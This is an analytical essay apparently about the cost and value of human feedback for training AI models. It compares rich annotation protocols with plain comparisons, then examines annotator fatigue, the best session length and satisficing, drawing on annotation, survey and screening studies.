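With three hours of human time, training on markings scored higher than training on corrections on BLEU and tied with it on METEOR. The full set of corrections took five times as much human time but scored only half a METEOR point higher than the markings. In a small human evaluation of models trained on the two full datasets, people judged 49 percent of translations from the model trained on corrections better than the original system's, compared with 43 percent for the model trained on markings.

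In the second row, marking words at random, with no human involved, produced between a quarter and a half of the improvement that human markings did. Evidently, further training on text from TED talks helped by itself, so such gains shouldn't be credited entirely to the human markings.

The fourth row, which bears on credit assignment, shows that the system did only slightly worse when the researchers replaced the markings with a single number per sentence, so that every word got the same weight. The same change did no harm when the feedback was corrections. The location of the errors therefore contributed little in this experiment, perhaps because a single sentence has few places where an error could be. Marking the errors may still have been useful, since a number derived from careful marking may be better than a rating given directly.

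Kreutzer and colleagues also trained on subsets of different sizes and report that markings became the more efficient choice after about 5.5 hours of annotation. This is hard to reconcile with the average annotation times, which imply that all 1,042 markings took only about three hours. The efficiency advantage of markings rests on small differences in score, and it is unclear when it begins.

### From highlighted passages to preference pairs

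In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) claim that rich feedback takes almost no extra time, which is the strongest claim made for it. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, write pairs of long responses to demanding questions about a document. Four annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in both responses, ticked reasons from a list and then chose the better response. The dataset covers 277 responses, with 145 liked passages and 1,303 disliked ones.

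The same Llama model turned the disliked passages into training data by rewriting each response one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, using the annotator's reasons. A response with five disliked passages became a chain of six versions. Each version counted as better than the one before it, which gave five preference pairs. The two texts in a pair differ mainly at the point the annotator objected to, which greatly reduces the credit assignment problem.

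CH-Wang and colleagues trained several versions of the model and had four people compare the versions' responses to 40 new prompts. They summarized the results as Elo ratings, a scale from chess that works like the Bradley-Terry model. A version rated 100 points above another wins about 64 percent of the time.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 1383 |
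| Plain comparisons of two responses | 277 | 1465 |
| Original response and its first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original response and its final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Single steps in the chain, a sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Single steps in the chain, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The full method's lead of 169 points over plain comparisons corresponds to winning 73 percent of the time. Because that estimate comes from only 263 human comparisons spread over seven models, its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points, or 51 to 81 percent of wins. An automatic judge that made 2,898 comparisons put the lead at 253 points, with an interval of 207 to 291. The model trained on rewrites was therefore very likely better, but it is less clear how much the annotators' extra work contributed and how much time that work took.

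Annotating a pair of responses took 455 seconds with the full protocol, 9 percent longer than the 419 seconds for a plain comparison. But the study describes no group of annotators who only compared responses. Its guidelines require every annotator to highlight passages, then choose the better response and explain the choice in writing. It is unclear which annotators the 419-second figure comes from, which items they compared, or whether they also had to explain their choice.

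The difference is also implausibly small. In 36 extra seconds, the average annotator would have highlighted ten passages and ticked forty reasons, which leaves less than a second per tick. In the movie-review experiment, each highlighted phrase added 5 to 13 seconds, with no reasons to tick, so ten highlights alone would add 50 to 130 seconds. As CH-Wang and colleagues argue, comparing two long responses already involves finding reasons to prefer one, so the overhead may be modest, but it is probably still well above 9 percent.

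A larger overhead would not necessarily overturn the result. If the full protocol took twice as long as a plain comparison, annotators could have made twice as many plain comparisons in the same hours. The first 277 comparisons raised the model's rating by 82 points, so the next 277 would have to add another 169 to match rich feedback, and additional data usually adds less than the first batch did. Rich feedback would therefore probably still train the better model, though the intervals for the human ratings are wide enough that it might not.

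### Is it nine times faster per pair?

CH-Wang and colleagues also calculate that their protocol produces preference pairs more than nine times faster than plain comparison. An average session takes 455 seconds and yields 10.4 pairs, one from the annotator's comparison of two responses and 4.7 from the rewritten passages in each response. A plain comparison takes 419 seconds and yields one pair.

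This count treats all pairs as equally informative, which the study's results contradict. Training on all 1,303 pairs produced a rating only 14 points higher than training on a sample of 277, a difference well within the margin of error. Pairs from the same chain share a question, a document, an annotator and most of their wording, so they overlap far more than comparisons of separate responses do. The researchers caution in a footnote against simply counting pairs.

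Another difference is that in a plain comparison, a person has read both texts and chosen one, whereas in a rewritten pair, a person has objected to the first text, a model has written the second, and nobody has checked that the second is better. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some intermediate versions may be worse than the original, for example because the tone has changed in only half of the response.

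Richer annotation raised the rating from 1465 to 1634. According to the same footnote, the method raised it from 1612 to 1634 for 9 percent more human time, but that step took no additional human time. The model rated 1612 was trained on final rewrites, which depend on the same highlighted passages and the same 455 seconds.

Even that comparison has problems, because the two models were trained differently. The models in the last four rows learned to imitate the final rewrites before learning from preference pairs, while the model trained on plain comparisons skipped the imitation stage. The researchers also picked the best of several training methods for each kind of data, which was DPO for plain comparisons and a different method for the rest. The imitation stage alone left the rating about the same (1377 against 1383), but it could still have made the next stage more effective. The amount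 of human work behind each model is also uncertain. The study lists 277 plain comparisons, but 277 responses make only about 139 pairs, and it doesn't explain where the others came from.

The most important missing comparison is with a model that rewrote its own responses without human highlights. Llama may have been able to improve many of them when simply asked to, in which case part of the 169 points did not come from the annotators' work. Kreutzer and colleagues could rule out such an explanation with their random markings. CH-Wang and colleagues leave model-generated highlights to future work.

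### Equal hours on long answers

The experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest to a test with equal human time. Its fifteen annotators spent about six minutes per question under both protocols, or roughly 285 hours per protocol for the 2,853 training questions. In the rich protocol, that time also included identifying missing information and writing a corrected answer.

The researchers used the rich records to train three reward models. One scored each clause for relevance, another scored each sentence for factual accuracy, and the third scored the whole answer for completeness. During reinforcement learning, the language model received a reward at the end of each clause or sentence instead of a single score at the end of the answer. A false third sentence therefore lowered the reward for that sentence but not for the first two.

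Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of this change in a separate experiment without annotators. The same existing toxicity detector scored a language model's text either once at the end or after every sentence, so only the placement of the rewards differed. Average toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with a single score. With a score per sentence, it fell to 0.081 and did so in fewer training steps. Locating the faults clearly helped here, unlike in the translation experiment.

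With human feedback on long answers, the advantage was smaller. Annotators compared 200 pairs of answers from the two trained models. They preferred the model trained on marked errors in 61 cases, the one trained on comparisons in 49, and neither in 90. Chance would produce that margin about a quarter of the time if the models were equally good. On completeness alone, the model trained on marked errors won 39 to 19, which is unlikely to be chance. It also made fewer factual errors and fewer relevance errors, while the model trained on comparisons gave less relevant answers than before training.

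Rich feedback therefore did at least as well as comparisons for the same human time, and it improved the specific qualities that annotators had marked. The researchers also measured success by those qualities, which favors rich feedback. Overall preference is the fairer test because the other model was trained on comparisons to do well on it, and rich feedback had only a small lead on that measure.

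A result from Wu and colleagues is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it compares two reward models that were given different tests. Their model for completeness ranked 70.9 percent of pairs correctly, while the one trained on overall preferences ranked 57.2 percent correctly. They take this as a sign that judging a whole answer is more ambiguous than judging one quality. But software built the completeness pairs by checking how much of the information in an annotator's corrected answer each candidate covered, and a rule like that is more regular than a person's opinion, so it is easier to predict.

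Unlike a single verdict, the marks did let developers choose how to balance relevance against factuality and completeness after annotation was finished. By changing the weight on relevance, the researchers produced three models from the same annotations, with answers that averaged 75, 99 and 110 words. The shortest answers were the most relevant, and the longest were the most factual and complete.

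### When extra labels made a reward model worse

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, obtained the opposite result with images. They used about 5,000 computer-generated pictures, each rated by nine people from 1 to 4 for how well it satisfied a prompt. One reward model predicted the average rating directly. The others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the picture was distorted, was photorealistic or contained the right objects, then combined these into an overall score.

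Given the same number of pictures, the models that used attributes predicted people's ratings less accurately than those that didn't. They fell further behind when Collins and colleagues counted each attribute as an extra unit of annotation.

The result is weak evidence about human attribute labels, because people didn't supply any. A vision-language model rated the eight attributes of image quality, and software checked the four that concerned the match to the prompt. People may have given different labels. The assumption that judging one attribute takes as long as making an overall judgment also turned out to be wrong. When Collins and colleagues later had people compare pictures on each attribute of image quality, a judgment of distortion took 56 seconds and one of funniness took 13. All eight together took about 186 seconds, three and a half times the 53 seconds for an overall judgment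 and less than half of what the assumption implies.

The attributes did harm even with the same number of pictures, which annotation time can't explain. All the models learned from the same human ratings, so the ones with attributes had strictly more data, but their design prevented them from using it well. They modeled every preference as a weighted sum of the chosen attributes, so anything people cared about that wasn't on the list could not affect the score.

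A second experiment supports this explanation. Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule that labeled a picture good or bad according to whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model that learned those three attributes beat one trained only on the verdicts. Adding the five irrelevant attributes helped little, and using only the irrelevant ones sharply reduced accuracy. The success was partly due to the setup, since the rule used the same machine-made labels as the reward model. The experiment still shows that the same labels can help or hurt depending on whether they match the reasons behind the verdict.

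The practical difference was also smaller than the accuracy scores suggest. When people compared new pictures selected by the two kinds of reward model, they preferred the simple model's picture 25.6 percent of the time, preferred the attribute model's 24.9 percent of the time, and were unsure the rest of the time.

### Equal numbers of labels are not equal hours

Metz and colleagues compared more feedback types than the other studies in this group, but used no human annotators. For ten robot-control and driving tasks, software with access to the true reward generated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description. A description gave the average reward for a group of similar situations. They trained each reward model on about 10,000 items.

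The other types often matched comparisons and sometimes beat them. Descriptions did best overall and lost little accuracy when the researchers added errors to the feedback, while ratings and comparisons lost more. Demonstrations did best on the only swimming task. Averaging the reward models for all six types matched the best single type in one task but did no better than the average type in another, so collecting all six is not a safe default.

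These results can't show which protocol trains the best model per hour of human time, because the experiment used the same number of items for every feedback type. Driving a simulated car well for fifty steps could take a person many times longer than choosing between two recordings. If a demonstration took five times as long as a comparison, as corrections did relative to markings in the translation study, a fair test would use five times as many comparisons as demonstrations. Descriptions also came with an exact numerical reward, which no annotator could supply.

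### What separates the successes from the failures

Rich feedback did best where giving a plain verdict already required most of the same work. Someone who reads a long review closely enough to judge it has already noticed several reasons, so highlighting them takes little extra work. People who can judge at a glance have fewer reasons ready, so a rich protocol slows them down more. The student in the movie-review study who took 4.5 times as long was also the fastest of the four at plain verdicts, at under half a minute per review. A developer can easily check this by timing the same annotators under both protocols, with the order of the items mixed, as Zaidan and colleagues did with their students.

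Successful protocols also asked about the qualities that decided people's judgments. CH-Wang and colleagues drew their list of reasons from a pilot in which three annotators highlighted passages in 100 responses and explained each highlight in their own words. The researchers then sorted these explanations into 39 reasons. Collins and colleagues chose their attributes themselves, and they suspect that a mismatch between those attributes and people's real reasons was one cause of their negative result.

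The training method also has to suit the records. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO, the standard method, could fail catastrophically on their chains of rewrites, in which the two texts in a pair are nearly identical. A developer who tried only DPO might have concluded that the highlights were useless. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of using the same records. They collected 3,516 annotations of messages written by AI agents, each with a preference, labels for leaked or omitted information and a written explanation. In the first approach, they trained a reward model on the annotations and used it to score new messages. In the second, they showed a language model the human annotations for the same prompt each time it scored a new message. They report that the second approach can work better. It keeps the explanations intact, but it applies only to prompts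 that people have already annotated.

Finally, marking where a fault is helps more when the model would otherwise struggle to find it. Scoring each sentence greatly improved reinforcement learning against toxicity, while training on single translated sentences worked almost as well when one number replaced the markings. The evidence for long answers comes from small models, and CH-Wang and colleagues say they don't know whether their method would improve the strongest ones. A very strong model might infer why people rejected an answer, which would make highlighted reasons less valuable. But its remaining errors might be so subtle that it would learn from them only if a person pointed them out.

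## How does fatigue change the value of later answers?

The timings compared so far are averages over whole projects, so they weight an annotator's third hour the same as the first, even though the third may yield less information. If a rich protocol tires people faster than a simple one, a pilot with short sessions will overstate how well the rich protocol performs over full working days.

### Why speed alone is a poor guide

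People get faster at a task they repeat. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) describes how the time per label usually drops rapidly at first and then levels off. It cites three earlier studies in which labels also became more reliable toward the end of a session. Both effects come from practice, and they increase the information an hour of annotation yields.

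Tired or bored people can get faster too, because they read less carefully. The table shows an annotator who starts at 60 comparisons per hour with a 16 percent error rate and later speeds up to 80. The figures are invented, and the bits come from the formula 1 − H(e).

| | Comparisons per hour | Error rate | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 16% | 22 |
| Faster, just as careful | 80 | 16% | 29 |
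| Faster, a little less careful | 80 | 20% | 22 |
| Faster, much less careful | 80 | 25% | 15 |

A developer who measured only annotation time couldn't tell the last three rows apart. A four-percentage-point increase in the error rate is enough to cancel a one-third speed-up, and few project teams would notice an increase that small.

To separate practice from fatigue, a developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on speed. Breast cancer screening has one, since doctors eventually learn which women had cancer. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 experts who examined the mammograms of more than a million women in England. After a break of at least 20 minutes, the experts took an average of 74 seconds over the first woman's images, 61 seconds over the hundredth and 55 over the two hundredth.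 The share of cancers they caught did not measurably change. They called back 4.7 percent of women for further tests at the start and 3.2 percent at the two hundredth case, and almost all of the drop was in false alarms. By both measures, the later work was at least as good as the earlier work.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts became more reluctant to call a woman back, which did no harm because the doubtful cases were nearly all healthy. They don't conclude that the experts got better at seeing signs of cancer. Greater reluctance can do harm elsewhere. In a Norwegian screening program that they discuss, false alarms fell by 19 percent over the first hundred cases, but cancer detections also fell, by 5 percent.

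Annotators who mark errors in text are probably closer to the harmful case. Like the translators Riley and colleagues studied, they tend to miss many more errors than they invent, so they have little to gain from becoming more reluctant to mark errors.

### What random order reveals

Even a clear fall in quality over a session may not be caused by fatigue. The later items may be harder, or the people who reach them may differ from those who stop early. The researchers in the screening study could check the first possibility because, in half of the trial, two experts examined the same batch of women in opposite orders. Both experts sped up and called back fewer women as they went along, so differences between the women couldn't explain the change. To check the second possibility, the researchers repeated the analysis on sessions of at least a given length and found the same pattern.

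Randomizing question order makes this kind of check possible for any question. If chance decides whether a question comes early or late, the people who get it late are on average the same as those who get it early, so any systematic difference in their answers must come from its position. That difference is the net effect of practice, fatigue and whatever came before the question. The comparison doesn't separate the three, but the answers a developer pays for reflect their combined effect.

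*Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality* (Galesic and Bosnjak, 2009) used this method in a web survey with randomly ordered blocks of questions. People answered later questions faster, wrote less for open questions and gave more uniform answers to grid questions. Practice could explain the speed, but it poorly explains the shorter and more uniform answers. Galesic and Bosnjak also randomly assigned people to be told that the survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and 75, 65 and 62 percent, respectively, started it, so a longer stated length reduced participation before fatigue could set in.

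Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) measured the decline in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* They interviewed about 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi, most of them twice, about their household's finances and daily life. Interviews lasted about two and a half hours. The researchers grouped the middle sections into three modules and shuffled them to make six versions of the interview, which shifted a section's start time by up to about half an hour.

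They used only the part of the delay that came from the version a person happened to receive. Comparing people by how long they had been talking could have been misleading, because a household that grows many crops takes longer to get through the farming questions and may also have more to report later. The table gives the estimated effect of one extra hour on how much people reported.

| Open questions ("How many…?") | Change | Questions from a fixed list | Change |
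|---|---|---|---|
| Money or goods given to others | −64% | Shocks to the household | −19% |
| Village savings groups | −28% | Everyday non-food purchases | −15% |
| Money or goods received | −27% | Foods bought or eaten | −12% |
| Purchases on credit | −26% | Types of livestock | −10% |
| Rotating savings clubs | No clear change | Five other topics | No clear change |

The abstract misleadingly describes these results as a 10 to 64 percent rise in the probability of skipping a question. The percentages are falls in the number of items people reported. For food, an extra hour lowered the share of listed items people reported from about 20 percent to 18 percent, so the unreported share rose by only about 3 percent. The range also leaves out the six topics with no clear change, and the effect of a full hour is an extrapolation because no section moved by more than about 30 minutes.

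The decline was roughly linear, but the earliest of these sections began, on average, 77 minutes into the interview. The experiment therefore can't show how quickly people tire in the first hour, which matters most for short annotation sessions.

The gap between the two halves of the table is the most useful result for comparing protocols. Fatigue harmed answers to open questions more than answers to lists that prompted people item by item. Open questions leave people to search their memory and decide when to stop. Span annotation is similar, since nobody tells the annotator how many errors there are to find. Jeong and colleagues caution that the two formats covered different topics, which may explain some of the gap.

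*Are We Done Yet?* (Ambler, Herskowitz and Maredia, 2020) found a similar decline on a smaller scale in an experiment in northern Ghana. Interviewers asked people in 1,106 households about the work of every family member aged 14 or over, taking the members in random order. Each position further down the list reduced the number of activities reported for that person by 2.2 percent. The median interview spent about five minutes on each member, so if the decline continued at that pace, it would reach about 23 percent after an hour, close to the decline on most of the open questions in Liberia and Malawi.

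Tiredness may not be the only reason later answers get shorter. Each activity that people in Ghana mentioned led to more questions about hours and earnings, and they soon learned that shorter answers meant a shorter interview. Jeong and colleagues tried to separate the two causes with phone interviews of 30 to 40 minutes. By the time they shuffled the sections, their respondents had been through many rounds and knew which answers brought more questions. A section's position still affected the answers, which points to mental effort as part of the cause, because someone who only wanted to save time would have given short answers from the start.

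The Ghana study also shows that a decline over a session can bias the results as well as reduce the amount of information collected. Families tend to list younger members last, and the researchers estimate that an ordinary survey, without the shuffling, would miss 10 to 12 percent of the activities of people aged 14 to 24 but only about 2 percent for those aged 35 to 59. The same mistake in annotation would be showing every annotator model A's answers first and model B's second. Model B would then seem to make fewer errors because the annotators had become less thorough.

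### Experiments that found little decline

Other experiments suggest that people can keep going longer than these results imply. In *Surely Shorter is Better?*, Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) sent 2,000 households in Austria a questionnaire announced as taking 50 minutes and another 2,000 a version announced as taking 35. People filled it in by themselves, online or on paper, and both versions took about 10 minutes longer than announced. The response rate was 34 percent for the long version and 38 percent for the short one. Of the 121 questions common to both, people skipped an average of 3.38 in the long version and 3.20 in the short one. On a set of questions in the final section, people who had already answered more questions showed no sign of giving more uniform answers.

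This is reassuring, but the test of skipping was not very sensitive, because a few people skipped a great many questions and made the averages noisy. Based on the reported test statistic, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 fewer skipped questions in the long version to 1.1 more, so the long version could have raised skipping by a third without the experiment detecting it. The two versions also differed by only 15 minutes. People skipped more than twice as many questions on paper as online, a much larger difference than the one between the two versions.

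Answer quality held up best in the survey task most like pairwise comparison. In 2015, political scientists showed 30 pairs of invented candidates for US president to each of 4,921 people on Mechanical Turk and asked which candidate in each pair they preferred. Every profile gave the candidate's party and education, both assigned at random. If people stopped paying attention, these facts should have influenced their choices less and less.

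A candidate's party shifted the chance of being chosen by 26 percentage points in the first pair, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. Party and education together explained 10.4 percent of the variation in the first choice, 7.9 percent in the second and 7.5 percent in the last. Nearly all of that drop came after a single choice, much too soon for fatigue. The result was the same among 1,613 people from a commercial survey panel. But choosing thirty times between short tables of facts is far less work than comparing long answers for a day, so the experiment shows only that simple choices don't wear people out quickly.

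*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) covers much longer periods, using three large Mechanical Turk datasets in which people described images, answered questions or made yes-or-no checks. People who completed large numbers of these small tasks kept a steady share of correct answers, although the researchers had expected quality to fall. How well a person did on their first few tasks predicted how well they would do months later. But these people chose how long to work and could stop for the day or leave for good when they grew tired, so the steady accuracy may come from people who are good at judging when to take a break.

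Task structure may explain part of the difference between these findings. In the African interviews, people could save effort by reporting less, whereas choosing between two candidates takes the same effort whichever one a person prefers. Span annotation is more like the interviews, because each error an annotator marks may require a type, a severity and a comment. This suggests that later answers lose value faster under rich protocols, but it is an inference from surveys.

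### Tiring annotators, or a change in how they worked?

There is less evidence from annotation itself. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, the students annotated seven batches of 500 tweets over ten weeks. Their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, was 0.92 in the first batch, 0.82 in the fourth, 0.64 in the fifth and 0.60 in the seventh.

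The students' speed shows why timings are misleading. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But the largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most after the students had stopped getting faster. They also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they didn't.

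The students also gave longer runs of the same label as the work went on. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues read this as a sign that the students had begun to work on autopilot.

The mix of labels could also explain the pattern. If the dataset's final labels were shuffled at random, the average run would be 1.6 labels long, because negative and neutral tweets are so common. In a batch where one label made up 60 percent and the others 25 and 15 percent, the average would be 1.8. A few weeks of unusually one-sided tweets could therefore produce the same pattern even if the annotators were fully attentive. A better test would compare each student's runs with shuffled versions of that student's own labels.

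The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students annotated a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. The researchers suggest that people who work at the same time are in a similar state and apply similar standards. But the students may simply have sat together and talked at times. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could hardly have reached the same tweet within a minute 901 times unless they had started together and kept pace. If they later worked apart, agreement would have fallen even if nobody was tired. The last batches also coincided with tests and deadlines at their university.

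The study therefore shows a serious decline but does not establish that fatigue caused it. Whatever the cause, a developer who saw only the kappa for the whole dataset would not know that the last batches were much worse than the first. That kappa was 0.76, which conventional thresholds class as excellent.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) comes closest to comparing fatigue across protocols. Fifteen professional annotators worked in three groups of five. One group picked the better of two model answers, another used a five-point scale, and the third set sliders to show how strongly they supported and opposed each answer. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour in the first group, 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third, so quality fell most slowly under the protocol with the most judgments per pair.

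This result is the opposite of what the interviews in Africa would suggest, but it is weak evidence. Du doesn't define the measure of quality, so a fall of 0.08 could be large or trivial. The slider group also took the least time, 38 seconds per pair against 45 for a plain choice, even though they had to set four sliders. With five people in each group, these differences most likely arose because some groups happened to contain faster or steadier annotators.

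The field lacks an experiment that randomly assigns the same kind of annotators to sessions of different lengths under both simple and rich protocols. Researchers would have to shuffle the items and include some with known answers, such as planted errors, at every stage of a session. A rise in the error rate from 16 to 20 percent would remove a quarter of the information in each comparison. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise, researchers would need about 1,400 comparisons with known answers from early in the sessions and another 1,400 from late in them.

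### How long should a session last?

Short sessions help if answers get worse over time, but annotators have to reread the guidelines and get back up to speed at the start of each one. The mammogram timings give a rough idea of how long getting back up to speed takes. Before the hundredth case, the experts spent roughly five minutes more in total than they would have at the pace they had reached by that case.

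A simple model shows how to balance the two. Suppose a session begins with s minutes that the developer pays for but that yield no information. The annotator then produces information at a rate r per minute, which falls in a straight line, losing a fraction d of its starting value every minute. After t minutes of work, the average yield per paid minute is

r × (t − dt²/2) / (s + t)

An extra minute raises this average as long as it yields more than the average so far. The best time to stop is when the current rate has dropped to the average for the whole session, including the start-up time. Solving for t gives

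t = √(s² + 2s/d) − s

If both protocols have a start-up time of 10 minutes, and the yield falls each hour by 10 percent of its starting value under a simple protocol and by 30 percent under a rich one, the best session has 100 minutes of work under the simple protocol and 54 minutes under the rich one. These assumed rates of decline fall within the range that Jeong and colleagues found for interviews, but nobody has measured them reliably for annotation.

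The table shows the average yield for other lengths, as a percentage of the starting rate.

| Minutes of work after start-up | Simple protocol (assumed decline of 10% per hour) | Rich protocol (assumed decline of 30% per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 73% | 69% |
| 60 | 81% | 73% |
| 100 | 83% | 68% |
| 180 | 81% | 52% |
| 240 | 77% | 38% |

Under the simple protocol, any session length from one to three hours comes within three points of the best result. Under the rich protocol, a three-hour session yields less than three quarters of the information that the same paid time could yield in shorter sessions. A developer who doesn't know how fast annotators tire therefore risks less by ending sessions a little early than by running them much too long.

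A longer start-up, by contrast, lengthens the best session. Rich protocols often have longer guidelines, and if annotators took 20 minutes instead of 10 to get going, the best session under the rich protocol would grow from 54 to 72 minutes. If quality doesn't decline, the formula sets no limit, which matches the advice of Taylor-Phillips and colleagues to let experts work uninterrupted for as long as they choose. The model also assumes that a break restores the annotator completely. If it restores only part of the starting rate, frequent breaks are worth less than the table implies.

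Session length can change which protocol yields more information. Suppose the rich protocol initially yields 20 percent more information per minute than the simple one, and both decline as assumed earlier. With 60 minutes of work per session, the rich protocol yields 7 percent more than the simple one, but with three hours it yields 22 percent less. A developer who tests both protocols in one-hour sessions and then hires annotators for three-hour shifts would therefore choose the one that yields less.

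## When do annotators settle for a good-enough answer?

An annotator can hold back effort from the first item, before fatigue builds up. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an answer that seems good enough instead of working out the best one. Choosing answer B after two minutes of thought leaves the same record in the training data as choosing it after a glance at its length.

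Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, described answering an opinion question as a four-stage process. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, apply a later version of this model to annotators and call the steps comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping. For example, an annotator rating the correctness of answer A, which names the right author of *Frankenstein* but gives the wrong date, has to understand what "correctness" covers (comprehension), remember or look up when the novel came out (retrieval), weigh the right author against the wrong date (integration) and turn the result into a number from 0 to 4 (mapping). An annotator who never checks the date may confidently rate the answer 4.

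Annotators can misunderstand a task even when the guidelines are good. Eckman and colleagues cite studies in which survey respondents tended not to read instructions or open definitions, especially when they thought they already knew what a term meant. Eckman and colleagues recommend putting any necessary definition in the question itself.

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick distinguished two degrees of satisficing. In the weak form, people retrieve and integrate information carelessly, for instance by stopping at the first answer that seems reasonable. In the strong form, they skip both steps and pick something that looks plausible. He argued that people are more likely to satisfice when a task is harder and when they have less ability or motivation. An annotator is therefore more likely to satisfice when comparing two long answers about tax law than when comparing two short poems, particularly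 if the annotator has no legal training and doesn't care about the result.

A few shortcuts can remove a lot of information. An annotator with a 10 percent error rate yields 0.53 bits per comparison. If they guess on one pair in five, their error rate rises to 18 percent and the yield falls to 0.32 bits. The time saved doesn't make up for this loss. Even if the guesses took no time, five such comparisons would yield 1.6 bits, whereas the four careful ones alone would have yielded 2.1. The guesses reduce the total because the developer can't tell which answers are guesses.

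### Where the shortcuts appear

A common shortcut in a grid of attribute ratings is straightlining, or giving every attribute the same score. An annotator might give answer A a 3 for correctness, relevance and clarity, when a careful reading would give 2, 2 and 4. The developer then pays for three ratings but gets only one rating's worth of information. Straightlining is hard to detect because an excellent answer deserves top scores on everything. It is easiest to spot on items that are clearly strong on one attribute and weak on another, such as a well-written answer with a false central claim.

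Checklists make it easy to tick the first acceptable options and ignore the rest. In *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, Lau and Kennedy (2019) describe a survey in which Americans ticked the personal traits that described them well. Fifty-seven percent ticked whichever trait came first, and 42 percent ticked whichever came last. But in two other experiments, on bad experiences such as foreclosure, position had similarly little effect in checklists and in separate yes-or-no questions.

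CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators tick reasons from a list of 39, which is long enough that some annotators might not read all of it. Shuffling the list for each annotator would spread the resulting errors evenly over the reasons, but it wouldn't ensure that annotators read the whole list.

A pairwise comparison gives annotators less to skip, since either choice takes one click. They can save effort only by reading less, and the obvious shortcut is to favor the longer or more polished answer. This is an inference from satisficing theory. If the longer answer is better in 60 percent of pairs, always choosing it yields only 0.03 bits per pair, however well the annotators agree.

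### When "yes" leads to more questions

Some shortcuts save people both thought and later work. Surveys often use filter questions, such as "Have you ever held a part-time job?", and ask follow-up questions only of those who say yes. As in the Ghana interviews, respondents can learn that saying less saves time. Researchers call the resulting false answers motivated misreporting.

Researchers detect whether people answer no to avoid follow-up questions by randomly assigning them to one of two formats. In the interleafed format, the follow-ups come immediately after each yes. In the grouped format, people answer all the filter questions before they see any follow-ups, so they can't learn along the way that a yes leads to more questions.

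Earlier experiments found fewer yeses in the interleafed format, but they asked about mental health, so people may have said no out of embarrassment. *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format* (Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues, 2011) therefore used mainly topics that weren't sensitive. The format still generally made a difference. The gap grew as people answered more filter questions and was larger when the follow-ups were harder, as one would expect if people were learning to avoid work. To the researchers' surprise, the answers they could verify were no more accurate in the grouped format.

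In *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) matched answers from a telephone survey to administrative records to check whether people in the grouped format were just saying yes to everything. The records strongly supported motivated misreporting and gave less support to this alternative, and answers in the grouped format were more accurate. But people didn't always misreport when they had the chance.

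Bach, Eckman and Daikeler (2020), in *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents*, give results for that telephone survey and three other datasets. The table shows the share of filter questions that people answered with yes. (The published table has the labels of the two formats reversed, as the paper's text and its regression results make clear.)

| Survey | Follow-ups per yes | Grouped | Interleafed |
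|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch web survey, April 2012 | 2 | 42.9% | 36.6% |
| Dutch web survey, May 2012 | 2 | 43.3% | 35.6% |
| US face-to-face survey | Up to 6 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| German telephone survey | 4 | 42.4% | 37.9% |

The interleafed format reduced the number of yeses by 7 to 18 percent. The smallest reduction, in the US survey of only 304 people, could be due to chance. The largest reductions occurred with only two follow-up questions, but the surveys differed in too many ways to show how the number of follow-ups matters.

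Bach and colleagues expected the problem to be worse among people who had been reluctant to take part, but they found no clear difference in any of the four datasets. This suggests that a developer can't solve the problem just by hiring keener annotators. Experience doesn't necessarily make it worse, either. In *Motivated Misreporting*, an overview of this research, Eckman estimates that households in a US spending survey underreported their purchases by about 5 percentage points in the first wave. People who stayed for all four waves tended to give better answers over time.

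### The parallel with marking errors

The survey format most like span annotation is the loop, which repeats the same follow-up questions for every event a person reports. Eckman and Kreuter (2018), in *Misreporting to Looping Questions in Surveys*, asked 1,102 people in Germany about all their past employers and all the places they had lived, with four follow-up questions about each. Half first said how many employers or places they had to report, then answered the follow-up questions for each. The other half described one employer or place and answered the four questions before learning that reporting another would mean answering them again.

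People who could see that each report led to follow-up questions gave roughly 2.5 reports, compared with roughly 3.5 from people who had committed to a number in advance. Employment records showed that the first group left out more employers, so the higher counts were more accurate. But the second group gave worse details. By the fifth event, they failed to answer an average of 1.9 of the four follow-up questions, compared with fewer than 0.3 in the first group. The two formats took the same time, so a researcher could get either a fuller count or more complete details about fewer events.

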